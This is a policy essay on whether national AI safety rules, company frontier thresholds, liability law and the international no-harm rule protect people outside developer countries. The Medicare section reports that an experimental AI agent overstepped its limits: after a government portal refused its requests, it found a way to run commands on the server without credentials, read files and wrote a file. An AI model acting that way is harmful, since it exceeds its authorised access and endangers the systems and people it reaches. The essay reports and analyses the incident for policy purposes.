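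One part of the order could help people abroad. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The main federal anti-hacking law, one of the statutes the order lists, covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. A prosecutor could therefore charge someone in Ohio who used a model to attack a bank in Nairobi, at least if the bank did business with Americans. But prosecution comes after the damage and doesn't change what the testers look for.

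The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, has much wider wording. It aims for a positive future "for the American people and the world", and the signatories call their controls critical to "a safe future for everyone", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangers such as chemical threats and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. It also agrees to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of its board check that these measures work. None of these commitments depends on location, so a company whose agent hacks into an Australian government portal breaks the accord just as it would if the portal were American.

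The accord is a single page, and Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor who considered only attacks on American targets could probably approve a company's controls. The reference to "everyone" expresses the signatories' hopes but would give a foreign victim very little to rely on.

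### Thousands of deaths, anywhere

The companies' own thresholds are closer to global scope than either government's mandate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition does not limit where the victims live. A model's capability is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, and during development for a "Critical" one.

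Anthropic used the same orders of magnitude, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. The 2026 version relies more on descriptions of what a model could help people do. For example, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses descriptions. A model meets one of its thresholds if it gives people with low or moderate resources enough help with such weapons to cause additional harm on a "severe" scale, which the company does not quantify. Neither company limits these harms to particular countries.

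These are high thresholds. The hypothetical Nairobi attack, with 120 deaths, would exceed California's threshold of 50 but fall far short of OpenAI's "thousands". That comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its framework is about what a model could do, and a model that can help kill 120 people in one market may be able to help with much larger attacks. Like California's $1 billion test, OpenAI's financial threshold protects rich countries better. Kenya's annual output is well under $200 billion, so an attack could destroy a full year of it without causing "hundreds of billions" of damage. The same loss in the United States would be less than 1% of annual output.

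### A threshold has no nationality, but a test may

To find out whether a model could cause harm above a threshold, testers have to imagine an attacker, a target and the obstacles between them, and each choice can favour some countries.

When testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, evaluators may assume that the attacker has to order DNA from suppliers who screen their customers, and conclude that the model's advice is not enough to get past them. Where suppliers don't screen anyone, the same advice might be enough. In a cyber test, evaluators may build a copy of a modern company network with current software, so they learn little about the risk to a ministry that runs programs from 2009. Language also matters, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Swahili. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can measure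 it, so it may never track a danger for which nobody has built a test.

Developers may also share test results with only one country's government. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity", but no other government, if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections. Google DeepMind's framework refers more loosely to "appropriate government authorities". A company's definition of severe harm can thus cover a patient in Nairobi even if nobody has tested for the attack that threatens her and nobody would warn her government about it.

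### Does a security mandate leave foreigners out?

Practical reasons, as well as wording, support the view that the turn to national security narrowed the protected population. Testing requires scarce staff, computing power and access to models. A body responsible for protecting one country will reasonably start with the dangers to that country, and it may never get to dangers elsewhere. Its findings also tend to go to ministers and intelligence agencies, who have no duty to share them with other countries such as Kenya.

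Defenders of the mandates can answer that most of the gravest dangers threaten people both at home and abroad. If safeguards stop a model from helping anyone create a pandemic virus, they protect people in Kenya as well as people in Britain, whatever the testers' motive. Cyber defence can also protect people abroad. The June order sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. Much of that software is used worldwide, so foreign users who install the patches benefit too.

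The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is evidence for both sides. The malicious program locked computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, and that every infected health organisation was running unpatched or unsupported software. A British tester who cared only about British patients would have had good reason to study attacks on badly maintained systems, and that work could have helped hospitals abroad.

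But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the attackers' method had been stolen from the NSA. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret to use it against foreign targets, which leaves everyone else exposed too. The director of the NSA now decides which models count as dangerous under the June order. The agency has interests that a body protecting everyone would not have, though I don't think this shows that it would ignore a danger to foreigners.

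The two arguments lead to different conclusions when a capability threatens only countries with weak defences. Suppose a model fails against well-maintained networks but can reliably take over hospital and water systems running old software that no longer receives patches. Suppose also that the United States and Britain have replaced these systems, but 40 poorer countries still depend on them. Experts expect attackers using the model to kill 5,000 people, all in those 40 countries.

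The defenders' answer fails here because securing American hospitals does nothing for the victims, and there are no patches to share. The British institute's mandate covers the victims only if their countries are allies. CAISI could take an interest if the attacks threatened to destabilise a region that matters to the United States, but it would then count the deaths only for their effects on Americans. Under the June order, the NSA's director would have to decide whether breaking into obsolete systems is an "advanced" cyber capability, and he seems to have little reason to decide that it is.

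The company thresholds cover this case better, though not reliably. Five thousand deaths are clearly severe harm under OpenAI's definition. But the framework's examples of a "High" cyber capability are automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and the automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model that exploits only old, well-known flaws in unprotected systems fits neither example very well. An evaluator could still rate it "High", because the examples illustrate a broader ability to carry out large-scale attacks, but one who followed them closely might not. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a threshold that fits this case almost exactly. It applied to a model that can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with a "limited security posture". The 2025 version refers instead to high-impact cyberattacks that cause severe harm, which covers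 the case only if somebody tests the model against weak targets.

Such a clean division between countries is probably rare. The English health trusts of 2017 show that outdated systems survive in rich countries too, and while they do, testers with a national mandate have a reason to include them. People abroad become more exposed as rich countries repair their own weaknesses. Adding a few obsolete hospital systems to a cyber test would probably cost little, but once Britain and the United States have replaced all of theirs, testers in both countries will have little reason under their national mandates to keep including them.

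## What can a country do about a model built abroad?

When foreign testers overlook a country's weaknesses, that country has to rely on its own powers. After an OpenAI agent entered its health-insurance portal in June 2026, Australia had to find out how effective those powers were.

### The Medicare breach, from June to November

OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

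The model then turned to a portal of aggregate statistics on Medicare, the national health-insurance scheme. When the portal refused some requests, the model found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. This happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra. It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why reports give both dates.

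Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare incident at first. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company searched the records of billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had written up the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

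OpenAI told Australia about the breach on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. It was unaware of the breach for about 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

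The email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials. The company apologised publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and by then its account included access to login credentials, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI has consistently said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

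Accounts of the number of sites differ too. OpenAI's post covers four organisations: Services Australia, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the activity at the last three "entirely normal" and said the agent had seen only public information there. The most likely reading is one confirmed break-in among the four sites, though the failed attempt at the Institute suggests that Marles's description was too generous.

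Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and set up a taskforce. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, was checking its tests back to November 2025, and would support laws making such reports compulsory. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

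On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and announced plans for a new AI safety regulator. The regulator would enforce security standards, outside evaluation of models and prompt incident reports, with "significant" penalties for companies that fall short. The government is still writing the bills and plans to legislate in 2027, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026).

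The recommendations are weaker than the announcement. The third is only that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting, and it sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. But Albanese told journalists that reporting would be mandatory. On criminal law he promised only "consideration", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. By accepting that recommendation, the government committed only to considering a new crime.

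### Did OpenAI break Australian law?

No official has publicly found that OpenAI broke the law. The taskforce was responsible for checking, but in September government sources thought a violation was unlikely, according to an Australian ABC report relayed by the Russian outlet The Insider in *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese gave no direct answer. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, a rewrite of other outlets' reports, says the agent broke no current law but cites no legal finding. It adds that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That reason is procedural and doesn't settle whether the law was broken.

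The computer scientist Toby Walsh said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). When a model does the hacking, it is difficult to find a person to prosecute. Australia's Criminal Code punishes a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. The Code also covers conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so OpenAI's location is no obstacle. But a model is not a legal person, and the staff who set a question about skin medicines presumably did not intend a break-in. The Code allows a prosecutor to prove a company's intent by showing that its culture tolerated such behaviour, though that would be hard to show from one test that went wrong.

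The review's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the problem of intent. It would apply where a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty when an employee pays a bribe for its benefit, even if no manager knew, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In the Medicare case, a court would ask whether a careful developer would have let an experimental agent onto the open internet without better monitoring.

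The proposed wording fits an agent that acts on its own, but it fits less well when a criminal directs the model, because the harmful conduct is then arguably the criminal's. The eventual bill may settle this, but the current proposal covers accidents in testing much better than misuse.

### What each power can reach

Governments most often regulate foreign models by setting conditions on access to their markets. Australia's safeguards will bind companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The effect of that phrase depends on what the duties cover. If they cover only products on sale in Australia, they would not have applied to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was not selling that model to anyone. If any company that sells one model in Australia has to secure and report on all its models, the rules would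 cover OpenAI's internal tests, because Australians buy ChatGPT.

The proposals seem to lean towards the wider version. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they include security controls during development as well as deployment. But even the wider version does not cover a start-up in Texas or a laboratory in Shenzhen that has no Australian customers. Such a developer's agents can reach the same portal, and it has no Australian licence to revoke.

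A state can also claim authority over conduct abroad when it causes damage at home. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a Melbourne businessman sue an American publisher in Victoria because people there had downloaded the offending article. This basis for jurisdiction covers nearly every kind of cross-border AI harm in principle, but the state still has to identify the culprit and either seize their assets or detain them, which is hopeless against an anonymous criminal running copied weights.

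Reporting duties are more modest and probably more useful. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies now decide whether to disclose such incidents. Australia may copy an existing rule that gives firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, the Australian government would have been told by 15 August instead of 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the incident, so it should be paired with a duty to monitor. It also requires someone to receive the reports, which Australia lacked for the first day and a half.

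The review also recommends making fewer government systems reachable from the internet. This works against any attacker, foreign or domestic, human or machine, and doesn't require the developer's cooperation. However, the country at risk has to pay for it.

| Power | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Services sold locally; a seller's internal tests, if the conditions cover the whole company | Developers with no local business; copied weights |
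| Jurisdiction based on local effects | In law, almost any harm that occurs in the country | Unknown culprits, and those with no assets or staff within reach |
| Incident reporting | Accidents and misuse that the developer notices | Harm that nobody detects; models that others run from copies |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Careless testing or release by an identifiable company | Perhaps attacks that a user directs; companies beyond enforcement |
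| Blocking a service | Use of that service inside the country | Users abroad, agents on the internet, copied weights, epidemics |

### Can a small country rely on Europe's rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread beyond Europe. She argues that this happens when the European market is too valuable for a company to leave, the EU's rules are among the strictest the company faces, and making a separate version for Europe would cost too much. If those conditions hold for AI, people in Australia or Kenya could get some protection from European laws that weren't written to protect them.

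The doubtful condition is whether a separate version for the EU costs too much to make. A company trains a frontier model once, at enormous expense, so a safety test of the finished model or better security for its weights serves every market. But the company can vary filters, features and launch dates by country quite cheaply. We should therefore expect EU duties on testing and security to spread more easily than EU rules on what a chatbot may show its users. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the AI Act, then still a draft, would spread in this way.

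OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and the models they assess under it are largely the ones they sell worldwide. This is evidence for the effect, but not very strong. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the Code may reflect what they were already doing.

Companies have also shown that they can treat Europe separately. Meta refused to sign the Code. In 2024 it withheld from European users versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, and Apple brought its main AI features to the EU months after launching them in the United States. The two companies complained mainly about the EU's data and competition rules, so these cases are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act itself. They do show that a company can hold a product back from Europe and still release it elsewhere,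 where people get it without the European protection.

Australia has about 28 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so few companies would redesign a model to satisfy Australian rules. A reporting rule may still spread to other countries because extending it takes little extra work. Once OpenAI has staff who can trace an agent's break-in and find the right official in Australia, they can do the same for Fiji. Kwon's promise to notify affected parties had no obvious geographic limit, although Fiji could not enforce it.

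### What X blocked, and for whom

X's response to the Grok controversy in January 2026 shows how narrow a block by location can be. On 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, X announced two restrictions. The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people anywhere in the world to put them in revealing clothing. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images were illegal. The announcement did not cover the separate Grok app.

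The second restriction depended on where the user was, so, like Indonesia's block, it did nothing about users elsewhere. It also helped some people abroad, because a block in Britain protects a woman in Nairobi from users in Britain, even if the British government was thinking only of women in Leeds. Users may also get around the block with a virtual private network, a service that makes them appear to be in another country.

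In principle, the worldwide ban on editing protected victims much more, because it applied wherever the abuser lived. But in February, Reuters journalists reported that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people after the journalists had told it that those people did not consent.

The national blocks may have helped bring about that worldwide change. Malaysia restored access later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, both after the company promised further safeguards. But Britain, California and the European Commission were also pressing X at the time, so it is hard to say how much the two governments achieved by themselves. The blocks gave them power mainly because the company had a reason to bargain, and less because of the blocks' local effect.

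Australia had already tried to make X do more than block content locally. After the stabbing of a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024, the country's online safety regulator ordered X to remove videos of the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but the regulator wanted them hidden worldwide because Australians could still watch them through a virtual private network. A Federal Court judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, reasoning that a worldwide removal went beyond the "reasonable steps" the statute required, and the regulator dropped the case in June. A court might be more willing to order the removal of a fake sexual image, which few countries would defend as news. But a global remedy would still let one country's regulator decide what people in other countries may see, which judges are reluctant to allow.

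### Suing a foreign developer

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets into a Nairobi hospital's computers and corrupts its records, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug. Her family needs a court that will hear the case, a law that makes the company liable, and a way to collect damages.

A Kenyan court could probably hear the case, because the death happened in Kenya. The family might prefer California, where the company has its money and would have to hand over its logs under American rules. Logs matter a great deal in these cases. Nearly everything Australia first learned about the Medicare breach, for example, came from OpenAI's search of its own records. But American judges can decline a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, India sued the American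 parent company in New York. The judge sent the case back to India in 1986, and the company settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

The second question is which country's law applies. EU courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, and Australian courts do much the same, while a Californian judge would weigh the interests of both places. The company's terms of service may require users to go to arbitration or to a Californian court, but they should not bind the patient's family, because the patient and her family were bystanders who never agreed to them.

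Collecting the money may be the hardest part. If the company has property or customers in Kenya, a Kenyan court can seize its assets or the payments it is owed. Otherwise the family must ask an American court to recognise the judgment. California's courts will usually enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave the company a fair hearing. But a federal law makes it hard to enforce foreign defamation awards that American free-speech rules would not have allowed, so a foreign mayor whom a chatbot had falsely linked to bribery could win a case at home and still collect nothing in the United States.

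California's statute on foreign judgments also excludes fines. If Australia's planned regulator fined a developer A$50 million and the developer had only A$2 million in Australia, the regulator could not use the statute to collect the other A$48 million in San Francisco. The developer would pay if it wanted to keep doing business in Australia, so a fine largely depends on the same leverage as a condition on market access.

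The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles for people injured in Europe. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative inside the EU instead of suing abroad.

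The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or the losses of a government agency, so a European counterpart of Services Australia could not use it after a similar breach. It also doesn't cover a model that the company has never marketed. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

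The Directive gives the right to compensation to any natural person, not only EU residents. But if a defective European product had killed the patient in Nairobi, EU choice-of-law rules would often require the judge to apply Kenyan law, so the Directive would not help her family. In practice, most of the people who can use the right will be in Europe.

### Lessons from reactors and vaccines

Lawsuits of this kind are slow and uncertain, so Tran's 2026 paper on liability for cross-border AI harm draws on fields where governments created alternatives, including nuclear power and vaccines. The principles it takes from them include liability without fault and shared funds for victims.

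Two families of treaties, dating from 1960 and 1963, govern nuclear accidents. Under both, the plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims do not have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. The operator must hold insurance. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims and may not discriminate by nationality or residence. The other member states enforce their judgments. Within the group of member states, this is close to global scope for compensation. In return for these obligations, the operator usually gets a limit on what it has to pay.

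Vaccine injury compensation offers a different approach. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVAX programme, which supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault fund for people in 92 economies who suffered serious side effects. A small levy on each dose paid for it. Claimants did not have to sue a manufacturer abroad, but they had to give up the right to sue to accept the money.

An AI fund could work similarly, with each developer contributing, say, 0.1% of its revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would contribute $20 million a year, enough to pay about $167,000 for each of the 120 deaths in the imaginary chemical attack in Nairobi. If 5,000 people died, the same contribution would provide $4,000 per death. A fund of this size could compensate victims of moderate accidents but not of the disasters that frontier safety laws mainly address, unless governments backed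 it.

The comparison is also weak because responsibility for an AI injury is harder to trace. A reactor has one operator and a fixed address, and a vaccine leaves a record of who received which dose. An AI injury may involve a developer, a company that modified the weights, a business that built a product on them and a criminal user, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Channelling all liability to the developer would be simple for victims, but it would also make the developer pay for other people's crimes and might discourage the release of open models.

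Tran also doubts that a common system is politically feasible, because countries racing each other in AI have little reason to accept one. The nuclear record supports that doubt. The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty system when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, so farmers in Wales and Bavaria had no claim under them. An AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave most victims without a claim.

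### How much leverage does a middle power have?

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about the politics of AI, argues that middle powers have little leverage over frontier development. "Middle powers" usually means countries such as Australia or Canada, which are rich and capable but don't host the leading developers.

Companies do most frontier training under American or Chinese law. If Australia shut out an American developer, the company would lose a small share of its sales, while Australian hospitals and businesses might lose some of the best tools available. The US government could also retaliate. TimesLIVE reports that it has already objected to Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and called a plan to make platforms responsible for users' safety "censorship".

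The Medicare case partly supports Leicht. Altman declined to appear at the inquiry and sent Kwon instead. OpenAI has faced no penalty. It added network restrictions and monitoring, but nothing on the public record suggests that it delayed or abandoned a model because Australia asked.

A country can arguably protect its people without controlling all frontier development. Australia mainly wanted prompt warning and tighter security, and OpenAI promised both before parliament had passed any legislation. OpenAI had commercial reasons to cooperate. It is involved in a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that still awaits state approval, and a partner of Anthropic's needs federal and state approval for an even larger one in Queensland. Both companies also want to train on Australian books and music, and the government has so far refused to change its copyright law for them. Public opinion strengthens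 the government's position, since 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity in an August survey that Pearlman cites.

Using these levers would cost Australia investment that it wants. Economists expect data-centre construction in the country to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and a government that blocks a site gives up part of that. Some Australian experts think the politics still favour action. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer, told Reuters that ministers seem to have decided that local concern about AI matters more than American displeasure. Australia has also joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier models, which could give it more influence than it has alone.

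So Leicht's claim seems too strong for duties that take a developer little effort, such as promptly emailing the right official. It looks much more plausible when a country wants a company to hold back a model worth billions of dollars elsewhere. The 40 countries in the earlier example, with their obsolete hospital and water systems, would need a company to do that, and few of them have a data-centre site the company wants or a market it would mind losing.

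## Does international law require states to protect people abroad?

A country with no data-centre site to offer can still appeal to international law, which comes mainly from treaties and custom. Treaties bind the states that join them. Custom consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds nearly all states. The argument that a developer state must protect foreigners from frontier models relies mostly on the customary no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states.

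### A smelter and a minefield

The rule began with a dispute over air pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Although a private company ran the smelter, the tribunal said Canada had a duty to see that the company's conduct complied with international law. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the smelter had to limit its emissions.

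The other founding case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States".

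*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from this judgment. The state must have known of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The presence of a danger on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it.

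### What the 2001 articles require

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law, wrote the fullest version of the rule in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The General Assembly took note of the 19 articles, but states have not made them into a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary international law.

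Under Article 3, the state where an activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other states, or at least to minimise the risk. Significant harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious. The risks covered range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disaster, which is how many experts would describe the danger from frontier models.

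The state must also approve such activities in advance (Article 6), after an assessment of the harm they could do abroad (Article 7). It must then notify and consult the countries at risk, although they cannot veto the activity. In the United States, neither California's SB 53 nor the executive order of June 2026 requires an official to approve the release of a frontier model.

Article 10 lists what the states should weigh in those consultations, including the size of the risk, the means of reducing it, each side's willingness to pay for prevention, and the activity's benefits to the state of origin compared with the potential harm to the other state. Suppose a model adds $50 billion a year to the American economy but endangers Kenyan hospitals, and a $20 million filter would remove most of the danger. These factors clearly favor requiring the filter. If the only remedy is to withdraw the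 model, the answer is far less obvious, because the article doesn't specify how to weigh American economic gains against Kenyan deaths.

Article 15 forbids discrimination by nationality, residence or place of injury, but only in access to courts and other procedures. An American court that hears claims from Ohioans endangered by a model should hear claims from Kenyans on the same terms. The article does not require a regulator to give a Kenyan death the same weight as an American one when deciding whether to license the model. The articles rule out setting the weight *w*, introduced earlier, to 0 for foreigners who face significant harm, but they do not require setting it to 1.

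The limit that matters most for AI is in Article 1, which restricts the articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission adopted this limit to keep the subject manageable, and mainly wanted to exclude harm from monetary or economic policy. But in its commentary the Commission goes further and says that the activity itself must have a physical quality from which the harm results. A smelter has such a quality, but it is debatable whether a computer program does.

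### Due diligence

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence. A state must take the measures a careful state would take, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. If the United States required strong safeguards and independent tests, and a model still helped to start an epidemic, the country might not have broken any rule. It would probably have breached its duty if it had ignored test results that showed the danger, although a court might not order it to pay anything.

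The care required rises with the danger. Under the Commission's commentary, states must take the care expected of "a good Government" and keep up with technological change, and rich states must do more than poor ones. The commentary draws on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned a warship built by a British shipyard and used by the Confederacy against the Union's merchant ships during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal rejected this argument because it overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they are insufficient, and it awarded the United States $15.5 million. Having won on that point, the United States would find it awkward to argue today that it cannot stop a dangerous release because no American statute lets it.

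In 2025 the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as Special Rapporteur, the member who drafts its reports on the topic. Her first report appeared in the spring of 2026. It reviews practice since the nineteenth century and proposes to identify elements that apply both to international law in general and to particular fields, possibly including digital technology. It limits the project to the duties of states.

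Due diligence settles very little so far. UNIDIR acknowledges that its legal character is unclear. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) told a Cambridge audience that scholars used to treat due diligence as an obligation in itself but now tend to see it as a standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation. On the second view, Kenya would have to identify a duty, such as the no-harm rule, that the United States had performed carelessly, rather than accuse it of carelessness in general.

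During the International Law Commission's debate in July 2026, Mario Oyarzábal, a member from Argentina, said that the Commission had also not yet drawn a clear line between the duties of states and those of private actors, or decided whether due diligence depends on territory at all (*Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, 2026). Both questions bear directly on AI companies. As of late May, the Commission's official guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), listed no draft provisions or government comments, so an authoritative answer is unlikely soon.

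### From fumes to frontier models

The argument for applying all this to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer state controls the activity.
2. The risk of significant harm abroad is foreseeable.
3. The no-harm rule covers more than environmental damage.
4. Therefore the developer state must regulate its developers for the sake of people abroad.

Critics of the claim about control can point out that AI activity is hard to locate in one country. An American company may train a model in a data centre in Norway, sell it through an Irish subsidiary and have a copy of the weights stolen by someone in a fourth country. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any one jurisdiction. Developing countries raised a related worry while the Commission was drafting its articles. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's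 former Special Rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that after the Bhopal disaster these countries did not want to be held responsible for plants that foreign multinationals ran on their soil and whose risks they could not assess.

The articles cover activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control" as well as those on its territory, and when several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply. Norway would therefore share the duty in this example, but the United States would still have it because American law governs the company. When a private firm does the work, the state has to set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but it doesn't have to supervise every training run. The premise holds well for a known company's decisions to train, test and release a model, but fails for what unknown people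 later do with copied weights. A state that takes the duty seriously therefore has to act before the weights are copied.

Foreseeability is harder to establish. Under the commentary, a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, and no model is known to have caused an epidemic or a mass-casualty attack. But the test is what a properly informed observer ought to have known, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. States must also take steps to find out which activities are dangerous. A government that knows why companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

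Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further by relying on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be grave and irreversible. They regard it as a general principle of international law and conclude that states already have a duty, as part of protecting the right to life, to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and that scientists have not reached a consensus on whether the risk is real.

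Their argument also has limited use in deciding whom a rule should protect. Extinction would kill the developer state's own people too, so a government that protected only them would still have ample reason to prevent it. The legal question matters more for a danger that falls only on foreigners, such as the model that can take over obsolete hospital systems in 40 poor countries. That danger is smaller than extinction but much easier to foresee, because a tester can build a copy of such a system and check whether the model can take it over.

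Solar geoengineering, another untested technology, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, but it could disrupt rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) argues that the duty of prevention restricts such projects before any damage occurs. But she found that, as of May 2025, no court had held a state in breach of that duty without material harm. She can cite high-confidence findings from the UN's climate panel about what would happen if a geoengineering programme suddenly stopped. Evidence about AI disasters is much less certain, so a court would probably be even more reluctant to act before one happened.

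Governments, as well as scholars, are divided over the third premise, that the rule applies beyond the environment. Most of the detailed practice concerns pollution, rivers and climate. Oyarzábal urged the Commission to be cautious about treating environmental law as a template for everything else. The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change describes the duty to prevent harm in strict terms, but the harm it addresses is environmental.

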